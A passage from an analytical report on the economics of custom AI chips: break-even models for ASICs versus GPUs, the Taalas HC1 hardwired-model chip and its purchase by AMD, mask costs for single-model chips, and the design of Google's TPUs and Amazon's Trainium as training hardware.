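In the break-even formula, the rule sets S at 2D and r at 0.5, so the saving equals the design cost after one year. Magaki and colleagues' other break-even points fit the same one-year period. A company that spends three times the design cost each year needs a 1.5-fold improvement, and one that spends ten times the design cost needs only 1.11-fold. The rule is stricter than a calculation over three years. To justify a $500 million design, a company would have to spend $1 billion a year and halve its costs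 with the new chip. Some of this strictness is sensible, because Magaki and colleagues assume that a better chip replaces a specialised one after only 1.5 years, against three years for a GPU.

The main example is Bitcoin mining, which consists of computing one fixed function over and over. Miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to reconfigurable chips, and then, starting at the end of 2012, to ASICs. More than 27 different mining ASICs appeared within about three years, in an industry with yearly revenue of about $563 million. The hardware split was about as complete as it could be, and it happened because the function stayed the same while the money at stake grew.

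Neural networks have not followed that path. In 2016, Magaki and colleagues estimated that a neural-network ASIC would do the work of Nvidia's K20X at 1/199th of the cost. No chipmaker now claims a cost advantage close to that over current GPUs. One reason is that Nvidia has since closed part of the gap by adding matrix-multiplication circuits to its GPUs.

The rule also applies only to large numbers of independent, similar jobs. Magaki and colleagues expressly exclude machines that spread a single computation over tightly linked chips. Training a frontier model is that kind of computation, whereas serving a model to millions of users is fairly close to the jobs the rule covers.

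In the follow-up study, Khazraee and colleagues concluded that many specialised chips should use older, cheaper manufacturing processes. But AI developers have chosen newer, more expensive 3-nanometre processes for Google's seventh-generation TPU, Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia 200 and Jalapeño. The break-even formula explains why. For a workload that costs $10 billion a year, a process that lowers the cost by 2 percent saves $600 million over three years, more than the whole assumed design cost.

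### Who leaves and who stays

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) examine when users abandon general-purpose processors and what happens to the users who keep them. They use "general-purpose" to mean CPUs and count GPUs as specialised chips.

Their model adds something that the break-even formula leaves out, namely that general-purpose chips improve in the meantime. For the same money, a buyer can have one specialised chip and keep it for T years, or a series of cheaper CPUs, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more work in total over that period, which requires

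*speed-up ≥ (e<sup>gT</sup> − 1) ÷ gT*

where the speed-up is the specialised chip's performance divided by that of the first CPU, and g is the continuous yearly rate at which CPUs improve. T depends on how many chips the maker sells. With few sales, each chip carries a large share of the design cost, so its price would pay for CPUs over many years.

Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a maker must produce for a specialised design to pay. When CPUs improved by 48 percent a year, a specialised chip twice as fast as a CPU needed a production run of about 1,000,000, and one 100 times as fast needed 83,000. From 2008 to 2013, CPUs improved by 8 percent a year, and the required runs fell to 81,000 and 15,000. Slower CPU progress therefore made many more specialised designs commercially viable.

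These thresholds do not apply directly to AI chips. The calculation assumes a design cost of $30 million and a CPU that costs $50 to manufacture and lasts four years. With 81,000 chips, the design adds $370 to the cost of each one, which makes it about four times as expensive as a CPU. The comparison then covers almost 17 years, far longer than anyone would keep an AI chip. The calculation also gives both chips the same percentage markup, whereas avoiding Nvidia's margin is one of the main reasons to design a custom AI chip. A $500 million design spread over a million AI chips adds $500 to each, which is small compared with the price of an H100.

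Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which sales of general-purpose processors pay for better chips, which then attract more buyers. When the largest customers switch to specialized chips, makers have less money for improvements, progress slows, and more customers have a reason to leave. They say those who remain are in the "slow lane". Some have work that gains little from specialized hardware. Others, such as scientists who run rare calculations, are too small a market to justify a design. A third group would be large enough together but has no way to pool its demand. Cloud companies can help this last group by paying for a chip and renting it out, which is roughly what Google does with TPUs.

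In AI, the GPU now plays the role that the CPU plays in this model. If the largest developers moved to custom chips, Nvidia would have less money to spend on the GPUs that universities and smaller companies use. There is little sign of this so far. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that shipments will grow in 2026 by 44.6 percent for custom AI chips and 16.1 percent for merchant GPUs. GPUs are losing market share, but their sales are still growing. They are also improving quickly. Shan and colleagues put the output per megawatt of a Vera Rubin system at 5.4 times that of the GB200, an earlier Nvidia system. By Thompson and Spanuth's logic, such fast progress makes a custom chip less likely to pay for itself.

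### How much cheaper custom chips are

Most published cost comparisons come from companies that make the custom chips. Tom's Hardware reports Google's claim that Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, costs about 44 percent less to own than a GB200 server, presumably per chip. If the two did equal work, r would be 0.56. Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed is about 8 percent lower than the comparable Nvidia chip's, which raises r to 0.61. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TPUs reach about 90 percent of their peak speed on transformers and GPUs only 70 to 80 percent. That would lower r to about 0.5, but both estimates of speed are far above the 30 to 50 percent that ChinaTalk gives as typical for training. Google's claim is also about what the chips cost Google, and outside customers pay its margin as well.

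Google's benchmarks show a larger advantage for the previous TPU, Trillium, with about four times the performance per dollar of rented H100s. But the H100 is a 2022 chip, and rental prices include a profit margin set by the cloud company. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 gives 30 percent more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. That means an r of 0.77, at which a $500 million design would need about $720 million a year of spending to break even. Tom's Hardware reports Trainium's speed and sales but doesn't compare its cost with that of Nvidia's chips.

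Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made the comparison with the most outside involvement. They found that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar, so r is close to 1. The result may understate Jalapeño's potential because only Nvidia's figures include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues say this technique cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it would otherwise be, but they had no results for Jalapeño using it.

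Several things weaken the comparison. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. The tests used a fixed prompt and answer length, which is easier to optimise for than the long exchanges of an AI agent. They also left out the largest recent open models. Nvidia's software for Rubin is also immature. Only SemiAnalysis' paying customers can see the full cost breakdown.

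Across these comparisons, r ranges from about 0.5 to 1 against recent Nvidia systems. If r is 0.5, a custom chip pays for any company with a few hundred million dollars a year of suitable work. If r is 1, it never pays financially, so a company would need some other reason to want one.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI saw its chip primarily as leverage in negotiations with suppliers. A company that buys $10 billion of GPUs a year could recover $500 million in one year through a 5 percent discount, and it might get that discount without deploying its own chip widely.

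### Delay, supply and resale

A custom chip competes with the GPUs on sale when it arrives, which are better than those on sale when its design began. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño's development extremely fast, at about 16 months from hiring the first engineers to tape-out. Even so, design began in mid-2024 and most of the scheduled production comes at the end of 2027. If the cost of GPU computing falls by 25 percent a year, a six-month delay raises a planned cost ratio of 0.7 to 0.81 and the break-even spending from $556 million a year to about $870 million. A one-year delay raises the break-even spending to $2.5 billion a year.

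Such delays are common, and some projects fail outright. Maia 200 came about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Its predecessor never ran Microsoft's AI services at scale, reportedly because its design suited image processing better than generative AI. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip after years of work. If a project has a 50% chance of producing a useful chip, and the company pays the full design cost either way, the chip spending needed to justify the project doubles.

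Software has long been one of the main obstacles to designing a custom AI chip. Etched says that other makers of AI chips have together spent billions of dollars on software with little success. Jalapeño may be evidence that this cost is falling. OpenAI had its coding system, Codex, write much of the low-level code, and the team got several large open models running within about three months of receiving the first chips. OpenAI has unusual access to such tools and to people who can direct them, so another company might not manage the same.

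A company that designs its own chip still has to compete for the capacity to manufacture it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, also makes chips for Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jalapeño and Rubin both need the latest generation of HBM. A custom design therefore avoids Nvidia's margin but not the shortage of factory capacity and memory. If the company gets only half the chips it planned for, it saves half as much, but the design costs the same.

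GPUs also keep some value after their first job. The owner can sell them or move them to other work, such as scientific computing, while a custom chip has fewer second uses. If this extra value equals 10 percent of the merchant option's three-year cost, the net saving from the custom chip in the example above falls from 30 to 20 percent, and the break-even spending rises to $833 million a year. The disadvantage is smaller for Google and Amazon because they rent their custom chips to outside customers.

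The greatest risk for a narrow design is that models change. Etched admits that its chip would be useless if another kind of model replaced the transformer, and a chip with one model built into its circuits is even more exposed to this risk. OpenAI was more cautious. Its engineers built Jalapeño for inference, but it runs models from several developers and even the video game Doom. They also decided against separate chips for prefill and decode, because the balance between the two shifts over the day and between model generations, which would leave chips of the wrong kind idle. If an inference chip costs 10 percent less than a more general one but sits idle for a tenth of the time the general chip would be working, its cost advantage disappears.

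## Chips built to run a single model

OpenAI kept its inference chip flexible because models change. Two start-ups have bet on less flexible chips, Taalas much more heavily than Etched. Etched builds the structure of the transformer into its chip, Sohu, but the chip still reads the weights from memory, so its owner can load a different transformer model. Taalas builds the weights into the chip too. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024.

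When a better transformer comes out, Sohu's owner can therefore load the new weights, while HC1's owner has to buy new chips. In exchange, HC1 avoids the memory bottleneck that leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle during decoding. Sohu still has that bottleneck because, like a GPU, it has to fetch weights for every token.

### How HC1 works

HC1 stores its weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory that encodes each bit as the presence or absence of a connection in wiring printed at the factory. Software can't alter this wiring afterwards. Each block of memory sits beside the multipliers that use it, so the weights don't have to travel from separate memory chips. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the circuits also fix the model's dataflow, the route that data takes through the calculations.

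Taalas says HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A chip that kept the same model in separate memory, at 4 bits per weight, would have to read 4 GB per token, or 68 TB per second at that speed. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 TB per second.

Some data still has to change while the chip runs. HC1 keeps the key-value cache and other working data in ordinary SRAM, which also has room for adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a finished model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a layer's large weight matrix W alone and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

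*output = Wx + B(Ax)*

Here x is the layer's input. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together contain 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. With an adapter, HC1 can follow a house style or use the vocabulary of a profession, but a correction this small won't turn Llama 3.1 8B into a frontier model.

To build in a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers and leaves the rest of the design alone.

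### Taalas's own figures

Nearly everything known about HC1's performance comes from its maker, Taalas. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic published most of the figures in *The path to ubiquitous AI* when the company released the chip in February 2026.

| Property | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Die area and process | 815 square millimetres, TSMC 6-nanometre | Taalas's specification |
| Speed | About 17,000 tokens per second per user | Test in Taalas's laboratory |
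| Cost to build | One twentieth of existing hardware | Taalas's claim, without a breakdown |
| Power | One tenth of existing hardware | Taalas's claim, without a breakdown |
| Time from a new model to a chip | Two months | Taalas's claim |
| Weight format | A mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers | Taalas's specification |
| Spending before the first product | $30 million, with a team of 24 | Taalas's account |

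Bajic calls the speed nearly ten times the previous best. Nvidia supplied the comparison figure for its H200, Taalas measured Nvidia's B200 itself, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis provided the figures for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras. The test used about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is short for an AI agent. Taalas put the chip online as a chatbot demo and as a beta service that developers can apply to use. Outsiders can use these to check the speed but not the cost or power consumption.

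The most favourable price comparison for HC1 sets what looks more like a production cost against the price Cerebras charges customers. kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, puts HC1 at about $0.0075 per million tokens, against $0.10 for the same model from Cerebras, and concludes that HC1 is 13 times cheaper.

The compressed weights also make the break-even comparison less equal, because it assumes that both chips produce tokens of the same quality. Bajic concedes that the mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers causes some loss of quality relative to a GPU. Taalas's second-generation design, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format, which Bajic expects to fix this.

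### AMD's purchase

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in data-centre GPUs, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, but did not give a price (AMD, 2026). Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien*, an Austrian news article, puts the price at about $2.9 billion, citing AMD's quarterly report of 4 November. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions AMD has not published, so the $2.9 billion in headlines such as Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B to advance AI inference* (2026) is closer to the most AMD might pay than to a fixed price. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November.

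AMD's product plans are less clear. In its August statement, AMD promises to integrate Taalas's technology into its accelerator roadmap and to develop systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. The statement credits Taalas with better inference "dataflows" and fewer memory bottlenecks, but it does not mention weights built into circuits. The closest reference is Bajic's remark about "building the hardware around the model". AMD may plan to sell single-model chips alongside its GPUs, or it may want Taalas's engineers and dense circuits for chips that remain programmable. AMD gave no timetable for the first products, according to *AMD-Aktie*, a German stock-market report on the completed deal.

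Taalas had more definite plans before the sale. In February, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform by spring and a frontier model on HC2 by winter. In November, coverage of the completed purchase still cited HC1's results with Llama 3.1 8B, a model that was by then more than two years old.

### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need 125 dies of the same density. Taalas is counting on a denser chip. It simulated the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips, or about 22 billion parameters per chip. At that density, a trillion parameters would fit on 45 chips. kaitchup reports simulated results of about 12,000 tokens per second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens. Bajic says HC2 will be considerably denser than HC1, but Taalas had not built the machine it simulated.

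Masks are a bigger difficulty than silicon. Each of the 125 dies contains a different part of the model, so each needs some masks of its own, and the developer pays for all of them before it has a single working system. The silicon for one copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up two or three standard wafers, plus replacements for faulty dies, because each wafer has room for about 60 dies of HC1's size.

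*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of this cost. It describes HNLPU, a system designed for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The most direct way to hardwire the model would be to shape the transistors themselves to represent its weights. At 5 nanometres, this would take so much area and so many different chips that the masks would cost more than $6 billion.

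HNLPU encodes the weights in its wiring instead. Every chip has the same transistors and lower wiring, which form rows of counting and adding circuits. The upper wires connect inputs to these circuits, and the pattern of connections represents the weights. Wires are enough because a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If the wiring groups the inputs that have the same weight, the chip can add up each group and multiply the total once.

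This lowers cost in two ways. The weights take up about one fifteenth of the area, so the model fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. The 16 chips also share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including the most expensive ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Sixteen complete sets of masks would cost $480 million, at $30 million each, but sharing layers cuts the total to $65 million. Updating the weights of the same model requires new masks for only the upper layers, which cost $37 million.

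These figures imply a simple rule. The shared masks cost about $28 million, and the masks for each different chip add $2.3 million:

*mask cost ≈ $28 million + $2.3 million × number of different chips*

At HNLPU's density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 133 chips and $335 million worth of masks. *Hardwired-Neurons* itself estimates the full initial cost, including engineering and manufacture, for several models:

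| Model | Parameters | Estimated initial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | $184 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million |

By the mask rule, about $307 million of the cost for Kimi K2 would recur with every new set of weights. Sharing masks therefore helps a small model much more than a large one. An update costs $44 million for gpt-oss-120b, about a quarter of the initial cost, but would cost at least two thirds of the initial cost for a trillion-parameter model. A denser chip, with 22 billion parameters, would cut the cost of the weight-specific masks to about $104 million, or less if Taalas really needs to change only two layers.

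Nobody has manufactured HNLPU. Its designers laid out the chip with commercial design software and simulated the complete system. Their cost estimates are inconsistent, with a design cost of $59 million to $124 million in the abstract but $184 million in the detailed breakdown. HC1 still provides a rough check on their figures. It has nearly the same density as HNLPU despite using an older process, and the $30 million Taalas spent is close to the $38 million estimated for a model of the same size.

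The performance comparison is much weaker. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* reports 249,960 tokens per second for the simulated system and 45 for a real H100, a ratio of more than 5,000. But 45 is far too low for a well-used GPU. At 4 bits per weight the model is 60 GB, so even an H100 that read every weight for every token could produce 56 tokens per second for a single user. This model uses only 4 of its 128 experts for each token, so the H100 has much less to read, and it could also serve many users at once. The simulated system's figure, by contrast, assumes up to 216 conversations in parallel.

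A fairer baseline would also change the economics. With new weights every year for three years, HNLPU supposedly gives 8.6 times as much output per dollar as a cluster of H100s. That advantage disappears if each H100 produces about 386 tokens per second, which seems modest for a GPU serving a full batch of users. But the calculation assigns the whole design cost to a single rack of eight systems, and a company that needed fifty racks could spread that cost across all of them.

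Long conversations are another problem for any design that relies on SRAM. Each HNLPU chip uses a sixth of its area for 320 megabytes of SRAM to hold the key-value cache. For the 70-billion-parameter example used earlier, that is enough for about 2,000 tokens of one conversation, so HNLPU also has HBM to hold the overflow. HC1 has no HBM, which avoids an expensive component but leaves less room for long documents and many users.

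### How long the model has to last

A single-model chip becomes worthless when people stop using its model. In the break-even condition, T therefore has to stand for the service life of the model instead of the chip:

*T > D ÷ ((1 − r) × S)*

If running a trillion-parameter model on GPUs cost $5 billion a year, single-model chips that halved that cost would save $2.5 billion a year and recover the estimated $462 million design cost, D, in a little over two months. The $5 billion is an assumption, since developers rarely publish what they spend on one model.

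That result is too favorable to single-model chips because it assumes they can be reused after the model is retired. A GPU's yearly cost is its purchase price spread over three years. If a developer retires a model after one year, it can move the GPUs to the next model but has to scrap the single-model chips, so their full price counts toward that one model.

The formula can include this. As before, let chips account for 60 percent of the yearly cost on GPUs, with a three-year life. The GPUs then cost 1.8 × S to buy. Let c be the price of the single-model chips as a fraction of the price of GPUs that do the same work, and suppose that the new chips also halve the remaining costs, such as power and buildings, to 0.2 × S a year. They pay for themselves if

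*D + 1.8 × c × S + 0.2 × S × T < S × T*

which is the same as

*T > (D ÷ S + 1.8 × c) ÷ 0.8*

The table gives the shortest service life, in months, at which a $462 million design breaks even.

| Price relative to GPUs, c | S = $500 million | S = $1 billion | S = $5 billion | S = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 15 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| One quarter | 21 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| One half | 27 | 20 | 15 | 14 |

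The design cost dominates for a model with $500 million of yearly use but hardly matters for one with $10 billion, where the main expense is the hardware that the developer will throw away. That expense grows with demand, because more use requires more chips. If the chips cost half as much as GPUs, the required life is at least 13.5 months, however high the yearly spending.

These months start only when the chips are running. Taalas needs two months to turn a finished model into silicon, and the factory then has to make the chips in quantity. Without counting manufacturing time, a model in heavy use for a year after release leaves ten months of service. That is enough at $5 billion a year if the chips cost a quarter as much as GPUs, but not if they cost half as much. A model that loses its users after six months leaves four months, which is enough only if the chips cost close to the twentieth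 of the GPU price that Taalas claims. Use of an old model usually declines gradually, so some of the chips would also sit idle before the end.

So a single frontier model could justify its own chip, but that depends on the value of c, and nobody outside Taalas has published a measurement of it. Before ordering the masks, the developer would also have to predict that its next model won't be good enough to replace this one for most of a year, even though it is working hard to build a replacement sooner.

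Providers often keep older models for routine work after they stop being flagships, and adapters can update a fixed model slightly. A small model built into a chip might also draft tokens for a larger model on GPUs to check. That would suit AMD's plan to combine the two kinds of chip, though AMD hasn't said it will do this. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to make up most of the AI chip market because they can support newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*. She said this in July at a launch of AMD's own products, but the table gives some reason to agree with her.

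### A chip for one training run

A large training run could also cost more than designing a chip. If a run costs $1 billion on GPUs and a specialized chip would halve that, the chip would save $500 million, which is the cost assumed earlier for a leading-edge design. Design cost alone therefore doesn't rule out building a chip for one run.

Taalas's method can't be used for training, because the run of 2.4 trillion tokens described earlier would change the weights 600,000 times. Each new set of weights takes two months to build into a chip, so remaking the chip after every step would take 100,000 years. The weights have to stay in rewritable memory, so only the architecture (the layer sizes, number formats and order of operations) can be built into the chip.

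Building the architecture into the chip gains much less, because reading weights from memory doesn't limit training the way it limits decoding. GPUs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed in training, so removing every delay would let the same multipliers do two to three times as much work. A fixed design could fit more multipliers, as Etched argues, but they would need more power and a faster supply of data.

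The loss on discarded hardware is also greater than for inference. A three-month run uses up one twelfth of a GPU's three-year life, and the developer can then use the GPU for something else. If a chip fits only one run, the developer has to recover its full price in those three months. By the same formula as before, the chip would have to cost less than one ninth as much as GPUs that do the same work, even if the design were free. A gain of two or three times falls well short of that.

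Chips also take a long time to develop. Even OpenAI's unusually quick project took about 16 months to reach tape-out, and large-scale production takes longer. Taalas's two months are not comparable, because the company starts from finished weights and an inference platform that it spent years developing. A developer that wanted a chip for its next training run would have to settle the model's architecture perhaps two years in advance. If researchers then found an architecture that needed 30 percent less computation, a chip that saved 30 percent on the old architecture would have no advantage over GPUs running the new one. The developer would also still need programmable chips for the many smaller experiments used to choose an architecture.

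For training, the economics favour chips that specialise in neural-network arithmetic but can run future architectures, so that several generations of models share the design cost and the hardware. Most inference also favours chips that can at least load new weights. The best prospects for built-in weights may be small models in products that seldom change, such as speech recognition in a car. At $38 million for a model with 8 billion parameters, and with chips at a quarter of the price of GPUs, a service that would cost $100 million a year on GPUs breaks even after about a year, and a car stays on the road much longer.

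## TPUs and Trainium as training hardware today

Google and Amazon already make programmable chips of this kind, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude partly on TPUs and partly on Trainium. Training frontier models without GPUs is therefore established practice. The same chips also run finished models for users.

Google built the first TPU for inference only and had to add a good deal to the second so it could train models. The differences between the two are an example of what a designer can leave out of an inference chip and how a later design can add it back.

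### The first TPU

Google considered putting special chips in its data centres as early as 2006, but decided that the few suitable programs could run almost for free on its spare computers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would force it to double its data centres. Google bought GPUs for training and designed its own chip for inference, which was running in its data centres 15 months later.

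The first TPU couldn't train models in practice because its engineers left out features that training needs. Its multipliers worked on 8-bit integers, which are usually precise enough to run a finished model but too coarse for the many small corrections made during training. It read weights from a separate memory and never had to update them. It plugged into an ordinary server like an expansion card and had no direct links to other TPUs.

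These omissions saved a lot of chip area. An 8-bit integer multiplier can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. The TPU had 25 times as many multipliers as Nvidia's K80, a GPU of the time, on a smaller chip that used less power. On Google's applications it was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the K80 or a server CPU. Part of that gap arose because Google's services had to answer within strict time limits, which kept the K80 from working efficiently, and because Google ran the K80 below its top speed to save power.

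Memory bandwidth limited the first TPU, as it limits decoding today. The chip had to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it read from memory to keep its multipliers busy, but four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested performed only 64 to 200.

### How a systolic array works

The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it, so the grid uses each number many times after a single read.

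The first TPU's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns. To multiply a matrix of weights by a batch of inputs, the chip loads one weight into each cell. The inputs then enter from the left. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to a running total from the cell above. It sends the new total down and the input to the right. The total that leaves the bottom of each column is the sum of 256 products. Each row starts one clock cycle after the row above, so that each input reaches a cell at the same time as the total it will be added to, and the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.

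In each cycle the grid takes in 256 inputs and performs 65,536 multiplications, so every input serves 256 of them. The chip ran at 700 million cycles per second. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, its peak speed was:

*65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second*

While the grid works with one block of weights, it loads the next block, which takes 256 cycles. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs 256 such blocks, one after another. The grid is fixed, but the program determines which weights it uses.

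Part of a large grid sits idle when the matrices are small. For the second TPU, Google simulated image-recognition models on four 128-by-128 grids and on one 256-by-256 grid, which take up about the same area. The smaller grids were busy 37 to 48 percent of the time and the large one 22 to 30 percent, so Google switched to the smaller size.

### What Google added for training

Google started work on the second TPU in 2014 and deployed it in 2017. The company kept the systolic array but changed much of the design around it.

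The new multipliers used a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has fewer digits than a 32-bit number but covers the same range of magnitudes, so very small gradients don't turn into zeros. The chip added up the products in 32 bits because losing digits in the sums would do more damage. The size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits, so a bfloat16 multiplier, which works on 8 binary digits, takes about half the area and energy of one for the older 16-bit format, which works on 11.

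Google also replaced the ordinary memory with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivered data 20 times as fast. Each chip got four links for exchanging gradients, which carried 496 gigabits per second in each direction. The links connected 256 chips in a grid whose opposite edges joined up. They took up 13 percent of the chip's area, which is fairly little for a feature that lets hundreds of chips train one model.

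The other addition was flexibility. The backward pass needs derivatives of every calculation in the model, and researchers keep inventing new calculations. In early 2015, while Google was designing the chip, researchers published batch normalization, which rescales the data inside a network and can make training up to 14 times faster. The planned chip would have handled it poorly, so Google's engineers enlarged the unit that does calculations other than matrix multiplication and gave it an inverse square root operation.

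The chip's designers couldn't prepare for the transformer in the same way, because its inventors published it in 2017, the year Google deployed the chip. Yet by April 2019 transformers were as common as the older recurrent networks in the training work on Google's TPUs. This is strong evidence that a training chip has to be programmable, since a chip limited to the best methods of 2014 would have been out of date by the time Google deployed it.

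The second TPU, built for training, was also better at inference than the first, which was built for inference. On one of the language applications from the 2017 tests, it ran 5.6 times as fast with the same batch size, and its response time was 44 milliseconds instead of 122. It was a newer chip with much faster memory, so this doesn't show that training features help inference, only that they didn't prevent the improvement. Google later designed another inference chip, TPUv4i. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) lists among its lessons that some inference tasks need floating-point numbers. Integer-only arithmetic had been a major difference between the first TPU and a training chip, but Google could no longer use it to make every service more efficient.

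### Planning in software or in hardware

Since the V100, Nvidia's GPUs have had matrix-multiplication circuits too, so both kinds of chip do the same arithmetic in similar ways. They differ more in how they supply these circuits with data.

A GPU does this with threads, which are separate sequences of instructions. It keeps thousands of them ready, and when one group waits for memory, the hardware switches to another. The chip therefore needs room for the working data of all the waiting threads, about 20 megabytes on the V100. The hardware also manages a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The V100's matrix circuits are much smaller than a TPU's (4 by 4 or 16 by 16, depending on how one counts them), and many threads work together to feed them.

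A TPU relies on Google's XLA compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The size of every matrix and the order of the steps are usually known before the program starts, so XLA can plan when each block of data will move from HBM to the chip and which unit will work on it. One instruction can start eight operations at once. The TPU needs no hardware to predict what the program will do next, and in the first version the control circuits took up 2 percent of the chip.

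Such planning suits neural networks because their steps are regular. It works less well for programs in which each step depends on the result of the last, which is one reason GPUs remain more versatile. For training, neither method had a clear advantage in early tests. On five benchmarks from 2019, the third TPU was 1.8 times as fast as the second, and the V100 GPU was 1.9 times as fast as the second TPU. But a TPU depends heavily on the quality of its compiler. Over six months, software improvements alone sped up the typical benchmark by a factor of 2.1 on TPUs and 1.3 on GPUs, whose software was more mature.

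Like Google, Amazon started with an inference chip, announcing Inferentia in 2018 and Trainium two years later. Each Trainium core has a 128-by-128 systolic array, separate units for other calculations, and software-managed on-chip memory. It also has a few small general-purpose processors for operations the other units can't do. The current version is Trainium3. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* describes a 144-chip system for both training and serving, in which a message takes just under 10 microseconds to travel between chips.

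According to Tom's Hardware, a Trainium3 performs 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 4.9 TB per second from memory. That is about 510 operations per byte, compared with 590 for the H100. On this measure, Trainium is no more specialised for training than a GPU.

According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), a tool automatically converts code written in PyTorch, the most popular programming framework for AI, to run on Trainium. Developers that want the last few percent of performance, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, can instead set the order of operations and the use of memory by hand. The start-up Reactor got one of its models running on Trainium within a couple of months, with help from Amazon staff and AI agents, but it still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

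Larger moves have taken more effort. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says that in 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers to get more than a million Trainium chips working. Another software company gave up on the chips even with Amazon's help. So software is the main obstacle to smaller developers leaving GPUs, and that obstacle shrinks as the tools improve.

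### Which models trained on which chips

Company announcements often don't make clear whether a model was trained on a chip or only served on it. A statement that a model "runs on" Trainium may refer only to inference, which doesn't show that the chip can train models. The table therefore lists only hardware that developers have named for training in technical reports, model documentation or public statements.

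| Model | Chips named for training | Number of chips disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | TPU v4 | None, but in several data centres |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | TPU v5p | Several groups of 8,960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | TPUs, generation not given | None |
| Apple's server model (2024) | TPU v4 | 8,192 |
| Apple's on-device model (2024) | TPU v5p | 2,048 |
| Claude | TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs | None for individual models |
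| Amazon Nova (2024) | Trainium, Nvidia A100 and H100 | None |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | Trainium and others, for post-training | None |

Gemini is the clearest case of training on TPUs, because Google has said it used them for one flagship model after another. Google might favour its own chip even if it were slightly worse. Apple had no such reason, yet it rented TPUs from Google, a competitor, to train its models from scratch. Those models were well short of the frontier, so they are evidence that outsiders can train models on TPUs, but not that they can train frontier models.

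Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, though it doesn't usually say which chips trained which model. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Rises On New Chip Debut Aimed At Nvidia And Google* cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon had installed more than 500,000 Trainium chips to help train Anthropic's newest models. "Help train" doesn't specify how much of the work GPUs or TPUs did, and it could include generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, which is inference.

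The same doubt applies to Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model that Amazon released in December 2026. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Amazon used several kinds of accelerator, including Trainium, in post-training. This is the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, and it often includes reinforcement learning. Mint also reports that Amazon serves Ergo on Trainium3 at more than 400 tokens per second. The subheading of ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) says Ergo was trained on Trainium3SR, a new Amazon chip, but this is probably a mistake, since the article itself describes the Trainium3SR as a chip for fast inference.

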